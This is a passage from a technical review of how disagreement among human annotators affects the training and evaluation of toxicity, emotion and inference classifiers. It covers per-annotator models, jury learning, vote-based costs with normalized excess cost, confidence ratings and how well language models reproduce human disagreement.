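Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave a classifier one output per annotator. The outputs share the network that reads the text, but each has its own final layer, trained on that annotator's labels. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. A majority vote of the 18 outputs predicted the majority label slightly better than a classifier trained on majority labels (F1 of 0.595 against 0.573). The gain came from fewer false alarms, but the new classifier also missed more hate speech, catching 60% of the posts with a majority label of "hate" compared with 69% for the ordinary one.

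On six emotions in Reddit posts, the separate outputs did better on two and worse on four when all 82 annotators were included. With only the 53 annotators who had supplied more than 1,000 labels each, they did better on four and worse on two, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The more consistent benefit was that the outputs tended to disagree on the same posts as the annotators did. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest using disagreement among the outputs to send doubtful posts to human moderators.

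Giving each annotator a separate output works poorly when many have labelled only a few examples. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead group annotators who tend to agree and train one output per group. Their method needs only anonymous ID numbers for the annotators. It measures how often each pair agrees on the examples both have labelled, then sorts the annotators into clusters, usually three.

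Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. The clustering had an effect in only 15 of the datasets they compared, since many of the others had just three annotators. Across those 15, the average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each category) was 0.64 with an output per cluster, 0.57 with an output per annotator and 0.53 with majority-label training.

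Part of this gap comes from weak baselines. On three of the datasets, the majority-label classifier scored about the same as always choosing the most common label, so it had probably failed to learn the task. Without those three datasets, the averages are 0.64, 0.61 and 0.58. On the six hate-speech datasets, clusters did barely better than individual annotators (0.72 against 0.71).

The cluster results, like the F1 comparison on Gab, use the majority label as the correct answer. They show that keeping annotators' labels separate during training can help predict the majority label, but not that the classifier works well for anyone in the minority. The final vote among clusters can still override a minority. If the four annotators from the targeted group formed one cluster and the other six formed two, the four annotators' label for the veiled insult would still lose by two clusters to one.

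### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide whose opinions count. Its model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's demographic details and what it learned from that person's other ratings. The developer fills 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system then draws matching annotators, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this with many juries to reach a stable verdict.

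On a scale from 0 to 4, the jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement and information about individuals for the rest. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (an error of 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). The jury model's errors for the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.62.

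Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities to see what juries they would choose, and analysed the juries of 16. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions, so the choice of annotators matters in practice. The study had no independent standard for judging whether the changed decisions were better.

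A jury's makeup can also vary with the comment. In one design, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to members of the group the comment is about. If the fixed seats follow the proportions of the pool in the example, the targeted group holds an average of 2.4 of them plus the six extra seats, or 70% of the jury. The veiled insult would then get a margin of 0.4 in favour of deletion, instead of 0.2 against it. A developer can therefore combine juries with vote-based costs by calculating the cost from the jury's votes.

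Fleisig, Abebe and Klein automate the choice of jury. Their system predicts which group a comment targets, and then how annotators from that group would rate it. Its error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the annotators were. It also predicted disagreement within the group more accurately. However, its predictions of which group is targeted are unreliable. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

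### The reply from the cost view

Kang and Mussmann can answer part of this criticism with the safeguards already mentioned: a diverse, documented pool of annotators and a check on whether low agreement follows group membership. They also warn that unanimous votes can reflect a shared bias instead of a clear case. If comments about one minority regularly had margins near zero, the check would lead a developer to find out who had voted which way before giving mistakes on those comments little weight.

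The check can miss small groups, though. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of both the population and the annotator pool. Ten randomly chosen annotators will include no member of the group 35% of the time, and five or more members only about once in 600 comments. If one of the ten is a member, the vote on the veiled insult is 1–9. Deleting the comment then counts as a serious mistake, with a cost of 0.8, and agreement is high. A search for low agreement would miss this comment even though the whole targeted group objects to it. Making the pool representative does not help, because the group is still a minority in it.

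A developer could recruit more members of the groups that comments often target, but that means choosing how much weight each group's views get, as the jury designers do openly. The check also depends on recording the right characteristics. In the data from Sap and colleagues, the division over anti-Black posts followed annotators' beliefs, so a comparison by race would have missed most of it. Clustering annotators by their votes could reveal such a division without asking them personal questions, but only if enough of them had rated the same comments.

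Even if a check confirms that low agreement follows group membership, it does not determine the cost. The result could justify giving one group more weight, reporting NEC separately for each group, or sending the comments to a human moderator. The case for human review is strongest when a decision could do serious harm and opinion is divided, as with a veiled threat that only some readers recognise.

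Votes on whether a comment is toxic don't directly measure how much harm it would do. Cabitza and colleagues recommend separately asking annotators how relevant or important each case is, which would help a developer identify the cases where correct classification matters most. Kang and Mussmann also allow outside estimates of the effect on users or of legal liability to replace or supplement the costs based on votes.

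Such estimates can reverse which of two comments has the higher cost. Suppose four of ten annotators recognise a threat, and leaving it up harms each person who recognises it ten times as much as leaving up an ordinary insult would. Suppose also that deleting a comment someone considers harmless is as bad as leaving up an insult. The signed cost of the threat is then 10 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 3.4, compared with 1.0 for a schoolyard insult that all ten call toxic. Based on the vote margin alone, the threat would get the label "not toxic" and a cost of only 0.2.

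## What a split vote or a confidence rating measures

In that example, the harm the threat does depends on four in ten people recognising it. A developer who asks ten annotators learns only how those ten voted, and in another group of ten, two or six could easily recognise the threat. Many datasets have even fewer votes per example. A developer who knew the exact share would still need to know what produced the split, because the four might hold a firm opinion or might answer differently next week.

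### How far a few votes can be trusted

Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic. Three annotators picked at random will all agree 37% of the time, and their majority label will be wrong ("not toxic") 22% of the time. With ten annotators, the chance of a unanimous vote falls to 3% and the chance of a wrong majority to 5%, with a further 10% chance of a tie.

A single annotator's label is often unreliable. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares such labels with the majority of five new votes on the same examples, which ask whether an image supports a sentence ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or leaves the matter open ("neutral"). The new majority matched 83% of the original contradiction labels, 71% of the neutral ones and 69% of the entailment ones. Unanimous votes can mislead too. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*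 (2023) reports new annotations for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Labels varied even on 12 sentence pairs that had received full agreement in an earlier dataset.

The vote margin from a small sample is right on average if its sign is kept. The true margin of the 70% comment is 0.4. Three votes can give a margin of 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1, with probabilities of 34.3%, 44.1%, 18.9% and 2.7%, and these average exactly 0.4. The unsigned cost averages 0.58 because it counts negative margins as positive.

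The bias is largest when opinion is evenly divided. The true cost is then zero, but three votes are unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives an estimated cost of 1, and otherwise split 2–1, which gives an estimate of 1/3. The average estimate is 0.5 with three votes and 0.375 with five.

| People who would vote "toxic" | True unsigned cost | Average from 3 votes | Average from 5 votes | Average from 10 votes |
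|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Small samples therefore shrink the differences between cost weights. A mistake on the 90% comment should count twice as much as one on the 70% comment, but with three votes it counts only 1.4 times as much on average. A comment that divides annotators evenly should have no weight, but with three votes it gets, on average, half the weight of a comment that everyone considers toxic, and a quarter of the time it gets the full weight.

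This also raises the normalized excess cost (NEC) of a good classifier. For example, a test set might have 80 comments on which everyone agrees and 20 on which opinion is evenly divided. A classifier that gets the 80 right and matches the recorded majority on half of the other 20 has a true NEC of zero, because both answers to a divided comment are equally good. With three votes per comment, its ten recorded mistakes cost about 5 out of a total of 90, for an NEC of 5.6%. With ten votes per comment, the NEC is 2.9%.

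Comparisons between classifiers are safer. If a is the classifier's answer, written as +1 or −1, the excess cost on one example is

(|Δ| − aΔ) / 2.

The first term is the same for every classifier, so it cancels when one classifier's total cost is subtracted from another's. Only the signed margin remains, and it is correct on average. On the 70% comment, three votes give "toxic" an average cost of 0.09 instead of 0, and "not toxic" an average cost of 0.49 instead of 0.4. Both are too high, but the difference is still 0.4. With vote margins, a few votes per example can therefore be enough to identify the better of two classifiers on a large test set, even though neither classifier's NEC is accurate.

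The argument does not apply to smoothed log-odds, which are biased even when their sign is kept. For the 70% comment, they average 0.54 with three votes and 0.75 with ten, and approach 0.85 as the number of votes grows.

### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

More votes give a better estimate of the split, but they remove it only if it was an accident of the sample. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on natural language inference. They showed each pair of sentences to 50 people, who rated on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After they removed unreliable workers and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

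A slider can distinguish ten people who are all near the middle from five at each end, whereas a yes-or-no vote could split 5–5 in both cases. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the others. One model assumed a single bell curve around one true answer, and the other could use several curves. On 20% of the pairs, the second model gave more than a fifth of the weight to an additional cluster. These extra clusters generally helped predict the ratings set aside, which random slips would not have done. One such pair depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

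The study supports treating some disagreement as stable. But most pairs still had a single consensus, so it gives no reason to think that every split vote reflects a stable division between two groups of annotators.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagreed because they lacked context and filled in the missing details differently. They showed raters a new set of examples as single words, as sentences, and with a full paragraph for the first text. Raters disagreed more as the context grew, with a rating variance of 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default readings of isolated words, while a longer text gives them more to interpret.

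They also warn that longer texts are harder to read, which could increase the variance without any real difference of opinion. Their other measure, the gain from allowing several clusters, is less prone to this problem. It rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but only to 0.22 for paragraphs, so fatigue may well explain the extra variance between sentences and paragraphs. This experiment suggests that showing the Civil Comments raters the message each comment replied to would not necessarily have made them agree more. However, the experiment used Wikipedia text, and missing context probably matters more in a conversation.

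### Different causes, same count

In *Scaling and Disagreements*, Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022) distinguish random noise, bias that depends on the annotator, overlapping labels and ambiguity. Labels overlap when two fit equally well and annotators pick one more or less at random. An ambiguous example has distinct readings, as when "it" could refer to a railway engine or the boxcar behind it.

Figures from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide what phrases in a text refer to, show that disagreement alone is a poor sign of ambiguity. Players gave more than one interpretation to 64.3% of the phrases, but only about 10% of phrases were ambiguous. Each phrase had about 20 judgments. If players independently made mistakes 5% of the time, 64% of clear phrases would get at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), so small error rates could account for nearly all of the disagreement.

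Uma and colleagues also tried training a network to make less confident predictions on examples where it is uncertain. This worked well on datasets with overlapping labels, less well on ambiguous data, and failed on subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language. The results suggest that a single rule for handling split votes will not suit every cause of disagreement, but the evidence is indirect because the datasets differed in many other ways.

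Researchers often assume the cause of disagreement. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that this reasoning is circular, because people take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. They also note that subjectivity and ambiguity can differ in how they affect one person's consistency. Someone with a firm personal standard for rudeness may always give the same answer, whereas an ambiguous example can lead the same person to answer differently on different days.

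A developer can distinguish two kinds of 6–4 vote by asking the same annotators again. On one comment, six annotators would always answer "toxic" and four would always answer "not toxic". On another, each of the ten would answer "toxic" 60% of the time. When asked again, all ten repeat their answer on the first comment. On the second, each person has a 52% chance of repeating it (0.6² + 0.4²), so only about five do. The second vote may well be 6–4 again on both comments, so the developer has to check who changed their answer to tell the two apart.

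### A model of the causes

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn this idea into a statistical framework. They borrow it from survey research, where the same person may report watching two hours of television a day in one interview and four in the next. In simplified form, annotator i's tendency to give a particular label to example j on occasion t is

μ(j) + δ(i, j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t).

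Here μ is the reading of the example that people share, δ is this annotator's stable departure from it, and β is the example's difficulty. The term ρ covers the annotator's habits across all examples, such as strictness, and σ covers passing influences such as tiredness. A vote-based cost depends on all of these, but a developer measuring ambiguity would mainly want β, and one trying to preserve different views would want δ.

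Chew and colleagues estimated the parts using VariErr, a dataset in which four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without being told whose they were.

Annotators did reject some of their own earlier answers, about 7% for a typical annotator according to the fitted model. An annotator one standard deviation above typical would reject 21%, and an annotator one standard deviation below would reject 2%. Which example they were judging made almost no difference to the rate. Annotators were even somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous examples, which Chew and colleagues take as a sign that they considered those decisions coherent even when others disagreed.

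The next analysis covered all the judgments, including those on other people's labels. The variance between judges was 1.16, meaning that some people were much stricter than others. The variance between examples was 0.94, and the variance between particular pairs of labeller and judge was 0.23. The variance between pairs is the best evidence of differing interpretations, because it means that some people accepted certain colleagues' reasoning more often than the judges' strictness and the examples' difficulty would predict.

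Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but their results support a weaker conclusion. The pairings account for only about a tenth of the explained variance, while the examples account for 40%. The largest source is differences in how strictly people judge explanations, not in how they read the sentences. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own labels, so a preference for their own reasoning could explain part of the effect. Chew and colleagues add that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. Their method is more persuasive than this first result, which comes from four annotators and one task.

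*Who and What?* (2026) similarly suggests that label variation may depend more on how individuals respond to certain items than on the annotators' characteristics or the items alone. In the framework's terms, that would make δ important, and a developer could not recover it by recording annotators' age, gender or politics.

Separating the causes of disagreement takes data that most projects do not collect. The same people must judge the same examples more than once to distinguish a stable personal reading from a passing slip. Every annotator should also label a common set of examples, because otherwise a strict annotator who was given mild comments may look lenient. Four annotators are too few to estimate how much people differ. Chew and colleagues also recommend recording annotators' expertise, how long they took and when they worked. Few datasets contain any repeat ratings, but Civil Comments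 has some, which Gordon and colleagues used to estimate people's stable views.

When an annotator rates the same item twice, a changed answer is also not always random error. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The labels followed much the same sequence but started one step apart, so the expert seems to have applied a consistent scheme from a different starting point. Because the study had only one annotator, it cannot show how common this is.

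### What one person's confidence adds

Asking one annotator how sure they are is much cheaper than asking ten people to vote, but it can replace the vote only if people tend to be unsure about the examples on which others would disagree with them. If two groups give different answers and each is certain of its own, we can't detect the split from one person's confidence.

The annotations behind the inference study with the 12 unanimous pairs suggest that this second situation is common. Annotators could choose several labels if more than one seemed possible, but they chose only one in 83% of responses. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concludes that much of the variation came from differences between people rather than from unsure individuals.

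Confidence still carries some information about agreement. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) asked three trained raters to label each of 700 sentences as emotional or neutral and to give their confidence from 1 to 3. The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. When only the sentences that all three raters had given the same confidence level were counted as emotional, kappa was about zero for the lowest level, 0.03 for the middle and 0.39 for the highest.

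Kappa for all the original answers was 0.34, so keeping only the most confident "emotional" labels improved agreement very little. Low confidence was a good sign that other annotators would disagree, but high confidence was weak evidence of agreement.

Troiano and colleagues also tried changing every "emotional" label to "neutral" unless the rater reported the highest confidence. Unanimous sentences rose from 392 to 486, but those labeled "emotional" fell from 304 to 56 while those labeled "neutral" rose from 88 to 430. Much of the gain therefore came from giving most sentences the same label, which produces agreement whether or not the confidence ratings are informative.

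Confidence also rose with the strength of the emotion. On the 304 sentences that all three raters called emotional, the correlation between the two was 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64 for the three raters. A confidence rating is therefore hard to interpret, since a 7 for toxicity may mean that the rater is certain the comment is toxic or that the rater considers it extremely toxic. The second meaning would distort a measure of ambiguity. It might be an advantage when setting a cost, because severity is closer to what a cost should represent, but a mild comment that is plainly toxic would then get too low a cost. Asking raters separately how sure they are and how bad the comment is would avoid the confusion, if they can distinguish the two.

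Agreement rose more steeply with confidence in *Decomposing Generalization* (Govindarajan, Van Durme and White, 2019), a study of generic statements, which describe a kind of thing instead of a particular one, such as "Bishops move diagonally". Ten annotators judged each phrase for properties such as whether it referred to something particular, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Agreement rose with confidence for all six properties. For whether a noun phrase referred to something particular, the estimated kappa was 0.21 when at least one of two annotators had the lowest confidence and 0.77 when both had the highest. The smallest rise, from −0.02 to 0.22, was for whether a verb described something dynamic, so even two fully confident people often disagreed about that.

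### What subtracting the midpoint assumes

Subtracting the midpoint of the scale from a rating to get a signed cost assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, as well as that confidence is linked to agreement. On a seven-point scale, this gives a 7 exactly three times the cost of a 5. Suppose that a rater who answers 5, 6 or 7 is right 60%, 80% or 99% of the time, respectively. The expected advantage of following the rater's answer over its opposite is then 0.2, 0.6 or 0.98, so a 7 should count about five times as much as a 5.

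A rating of 4, the midpoint, must also mean that a mistake would have zero cost. A cost of zero is reasonable if the rater chose 4 because both decisions seemed equally good. But a rater may also choose 4 because they didn't understand the comment, even if a mistake on it would do great harm.

Confidence ratings from different annotators are comparable only if the annotators use the scale in the same way. Govindarajan and colleagues found that some annotators used all five confidence levels while others only answered "totally confident". They therefore rescaled the ratings with ridit scoring, which replaces each rating with the share of that annotator's ratings that are lower plus half the share that are equal. A top rating becomes 0.95 (0.9 + 0.05) if the annotator gives it 10% of the time, and 0.5 if the annotator always gives it.

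But rescaling can move the zero point. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski adjusted each rater's slider positions so that every batch averaged zero. As they note, if most pairs in a batch were valid inferences, zero would mean "valid" instead of "neutral". This did not harm their study, which compared ratings of the same pair, but it would be a serious fault in a signed cost. If a rater happened to see mostly toxic comments, rescaling would relabel some of them as harmless. It is safer to ask for the label and the confidence separately, as Govindarajan and colleagues did, and rescale only the confidence.

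### Confidence ratings from language models

A single language model can rate a whole dataset, which avoids differences in how raters use the scale. The other two assumptions must still hold, and the model's confidence must also match how people's votes split.

Kang and Mussmann checked this because the costs for their plant photographs were based on a model's ratings. They had a model rate 500 Jigsaw comments and 300 Turkey images that already had human votes. The model's labels matched the human ones on 72.6% of the comments and 68.0% of the images. Calling every comment harmless would match about 92% of the labels in a random sample of Civil Comments, so either 72.6% is a poor result or the sample had many more toxic comments than usual.

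The costs matched much less closely than the labels. The rank correlation between model-derived and human-derived unsigned costs was 0.087 on Jigsaw, barely distinguishable from zero (p = 0.052), and 0.249 on Turkey. Kang and Mussmann say that the ratings capture some, but not all, of the information in human disagreement. This overstates the result for Jigsaw, where the model's confidence would hardly help to predict which comments divide people.

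Noise in the human votes lowers these correlations but cannot explain most of the shortfall. For noise to reduce a correlation of 0.5 between the model's costs and the true costs to 0.087, about 97% of the variation in the human-derived costs would have to be random. Kang and Mussmann recommend using votes from several annotators wherever they exist and treating their plant results with caution.

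How a developer obtains the model's uncertainty also matters. One way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers as votes. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to name the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments. They collected 40 answers per comment from each model and compared them with votes from three to five people. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on human labels for this task. The comparison may favor RoBERTa, since its training data came from the same collection as the 2,000 comments.

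The models did best on emotions that people express with obvious words, such as gratitude, and worst on those that depend on context, such as realization. Inoshita and colleagues stress that human votes vary because people differ in background and perception, while a model's repeated answers vary because it spreads its probability over several possible answers.

Asking a model what share of people would choose each label tracks differences in human disagreement better than asking it for a label repeatedly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 120 settings, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The stated share did better in 95% of the settings.

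They also found that some reasoning models, which are trained on problems with a single checkable answer such as mathematics, did worse on contested examples. These models came closer to the human votes than comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons on examples with high human disagreement, but in 62% on a random sample, where people mostly agreed. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually helped, so the problem seems to be training for single answers, not reasoning itself. The models in this test, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, are now old.

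In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, with extra reasoning turned off, for the probability of each category on news sentences and on possible hate speech. In all six combinations of model and dataset, these probabilities were closer to the human votes than the model's single most likely label was. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes was 0.13 with probabilities and 0.26 with single labels.

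A model can easily beat a single label without distinguishing contested comments from unanimous ones. Suppose half of all comments are unanimous, half split 60/40, and a model always picks the majority label. Its average divergence from the annotators' votes is 0.12 if it gives that label 100% probability every time, but only 0.07 if it gives 90% every time.

Wang and Li's stronger evidence comes from comparing sentences to which a model gave the same label. When the models assigned a higher probability to "factual" or "writer opinion", more of the five human annotators generally chose that label. There was no comparable trend for "mixed", the category where ambiguity is perhaps most likely. Newer models' probabilities therefore contain information about human votes, but this is far from showing that they could replace the votes in a cost signal.

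Disagreement among different models may be more useful than the confidence of one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with human coders across 14 studies. The models disagreed with the coders mainly on texts that also divided the coders, and they disagreed with one another much more on those texts. A developer with a limited budget could therefore run several models first and buy extra human votes for the examples where they differ. This would miss examples that all the models mislabel in the same way, so some of the human votes should go to examples where the models agree.

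## What cost-weighted scores show about a classifier

Votes from several people are the best available source of costs for a question like toxicity, though they are noisy. Kang and Mussmann used such costs to compare classifiers' error rates with their normalized excess cost (NEC), the share of a test set's total cost that falls on misclassified examples. Researchers mostly rely on scores like the error rate. Flores and colleagues had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common score for yes-or-no classifiers, appearing in more than half of the papers.

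Kang and Mussmann used four real datasets and one synthetic dataset. The real ones are the Jigsaw comments, the Turkey images, the iNaturalist plant photographs and the American health survey NHANES. For Jigsaw and Turkey, the costs are smoothed log-odds. In the synthetic dataset, the costs depend almost entirely on the input.

The simplest Jigsaw classifier used only weighted word counts. The others used RoBERTa, an older language model, either "frozen", with only a simple classifier trained on its output, or "fine-tuned", with the whole network trained further. The image classifiers used the ResNet-50 network in the same two ways. The NHANES classifier combined many small decision trees and used only age, gender, race or ethnicity, and body mass index as inputs. The table gives averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

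| Dataset | Classifier | Error rate | NEC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Word counts | 5.3% | 1.8% | 3.0 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa, frozen | 7.6% | 3.3% | 2.3 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| Turkey | ResNet-50, frozen | 6.7% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| Turkey | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 4.8% | 2.3% | 2.1 |
| NHANES | Decision trees | 21.7% | 14.8% | 1.5 |
| iNaturalist | ResNet-50, frozen | 11.7% | 10.4% | 1.1 |
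| iNaturalist | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 11.1% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Synthetic | Logistic regression | 4.6% | 0.5% | 9.1 |

NEC is lower than the error rate in every row, so the misclassified examples have a lower average cost than the examples as a whole. On Jigsaw, the average comment that the word-count classifier misclassified had a third of the cost of the average comment overall. Kang and Mussmann conclude that most of its mistakes are on comments that divided the annotators, and that its 5% error rate makes it look worse than it is.

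*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, also found that every model's errors were concentrated on the comments that divided the annotators. The models contradicted the majority label on 30–45% of these comments, about as often as a randomly chosen annotator would (one third).

Kang and Mussmann suggest that the ratio of the two scores depends mainly on the task and its costs, since both scores fell together as they increased the Jigsaw training data from 1,000 to 100,000 comments. But fine-tuning raised the ratio on Turkey from 1.6 to 2.1, and on the synthetic data one can calculate how much it depends on the classifier. If ρ is the correlation between a linear classifier's score and the signed cost, then

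error rate = arccos(ρ)/π and NEC = (1 − ρ)/2.

Guessing (ρ = 0) gives an error rate and an NEC of 50%, a ratio of 1. A correlation of 0.99 gives 4.5% and 0.5%, almost exactly the figures in the table. The best possible classifier would have an error rate of 3.2% and an NEC of 0.25%, a ratio of 13. As the classifier improves, its remaining mistakes are closer to the boundary, where they add almost nothing to the NEC.

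### A classifier that never flags anything

An NEC of 1.8% is far below the 50% that random guessing gets, but guessing is an easy standard to beat. A classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of only 8.0% on the data from Borkan and colleagues. Its NEC would be lower still if toxic comments tend to be the contested ones, and Kang and Mussmann note that the rarer category in their datasets does tend to have lower costs.

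Kang and Mussmann don't report the NEC of a constant answer, but it can be estimated from their other results. For each example, exactly one of the two constant answers is wrong, so the NECs of "always yes" and "always no" add up to 100%. They also trained classifiers with focal loss, a training penalty that in its stronger settings led the classifiers to put nearly everything in one category. These classifiers had an NEC of about 97% on Jigsaw, 94–95% on Turkey, 90% on iNaturalist and 82–85% on NHANES. The opposite constant answer would then have an NEC of about 3%, 5–6%, 10% and 15–18%, respectively.

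By this estimate, the frozen RoBERTa classifier (NEC 3.3%) does worse on Jigsaw than never flagging anything, even though its error rate is slightly lower (7.6% against 8.0%). On iNaturalist, the frozen network (10.4%) is no better than a constant answer, and the fine-tuned one (9.3%) is barely better. The NHANES classifier (14.8%) may be only slightly better than a constant answer.

*Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2015) had already dealt with this problem for costs measured in money. It describes a normalized cost that, like NEC, divides by the cost of getting everything wrong, but then uses a different score called savings. Savings is the fraction by which a classifier reduces the cost of always giving the same answer, using whichever answer costs less. The next table gives savings in both error rate and cost. For Turkey,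 it uses the 9.7% share of injured birds from *A data-centric approach for improving ambiguous labels* (2021), which had the same number of images but only three annotations for each.

| Classifier | Errors avoided | Cost avoided (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, word counts | 33% | 34–37% |
| Jigsaw, RoBERTa, frozen | 6% | −24% to −17% |
| Jigsaw, RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 41% | 33–37% |
| Turkey, ResNet-50, frozen | 31% | 12–27% |
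| Turkey, ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 51% | 52–60% |

Compared with never flagging anything, the word-count classifier avoids about a third of the errors and about a third of the cost, so the large gap between its 5.3% error rate and its 1.8% NEC disappears. Never flagging anything also has an error rate about three times its NEC (8.0% against 2.7%), so a ratio of 3 is no evidence that a classifier has learned to get the clear cases right. The ratio mostly reflects how contested the toxic comments are.

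These baselines are all inferred on the assumption that the collapse was nearly total. It can't have been total in both NHANES settings, because two constant classifiers would have had identical scores, and these scores differ by almost three points. An NEC of 97% could also come from a classifier that had learned the answers in reverse, so the estimates rely on Kang and Mussmann's description of a collapse into one category. The Jigsaw estimate is at least plausible. It implies that an average toxic comment has about a third of the cost of an average comment. With ten votes each, that is roughly the ratio between the costs of a 7–3 vote (0.69) and a unanimous one (2.40). Anyone with the data could quickly check the baselines by scoring the two constant answers.

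If the estimate is right, a site that deleted nothing would have an NEC of about 3%. This also calls the costs into question, since few moderators would think the site had prevented 97% of the possible harm. The score is so low because deleting a plainly harmless comment has the same assigned cost as leaving up a plainly toxic one, and plainly harmless comments are far more common. A site that deletes nothing therefore gets credit for leaving up a very large number of comments that no sensible system would delete.

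### Does NEC change which classifier wins?

A cost-weighted score such as NEC usually doesn't rank classifiers differently from the error rate. Across the training methods and models they tried, Kang and Mussmann report a rank correlation of about 0.95–0.98 between the two scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. They accept that the scores differ because they weight the same errors differently, not because they rank the methods differently.

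Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, offer a likely explanation. They simulated predictions about which customers would leave a company or default on a loan, and compared the rankings from many scores with the ranking by total cost. Plain accuracy agreed well with the cost ranking when the more common category also had the costlier mistakes. Jigsaw appears to be such a case, since harmless comments are more common and, on average, less contested.

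The costs also vary too little to disrupt the ranking. In simulations by Lombardo and colleagues, a score based on average costs became unreliable when 2% or fewer of customers brought in 60% or more of revenue. Vote-based costs are much more even. If 5% of comments had 100 unanimous votes each and the rest had ten, that 5% would carry only about 9% of the total cost under log-odds.

A high correlation over many classifiers can still hide a difference between the best two, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. On Jigsaw, the fine-tuned RoBERTa has a clearly lower error rate than the word-count classifier (4.7% against 5.3%), but their NECs are practically the same (1.78% and 1.76%). On a test set of 180,000 comments, RoBERTa would make about 1,100 fewer mistakes without reducing the total cost. A developer who accepted the costs would have little reason to pay for the larger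 model. This is the paper's best example of NEC changing a practical decision.

NEC correlates somewhat less strongly with scores for predicted probabilities. Its rank correlation is about 0.90 with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, and 0.85–0.89 with log-loss (cross-entropy). Flores and colleagues show that the Brier score equals the average regret over every possible ratio between the costs of the two kinds of mistake, which is why it should be related to NEC.

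Scores that treat the two categories differently correlate much less with NEC. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones. F2 is a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. On Jigsaw, NEC has a rank correlation of 0.41 with the balanced error rate (1 minus balanced accuracy) and 0.02 with 1 − F2, so ranking classifiers by F2 gives almost no information about their ranking by NEC.

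Writing each score as a set of costs, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) does, shows the reason. Balanced accuracy makes the cost of a mistake inversely proportional to how common the true category is. If 8% of comments are toxic, missing one counts as much as 11.5 false alarms (92/8). In F2, a miss counts as much as four false alarms. In NEC, the cost depends on the votes, and the inferred baseline implies that an average toxic comment counts only about a third as much as an average harmless one. Changing a classifier to flag more comments can therefore improve its F2 while worsening its NEC.

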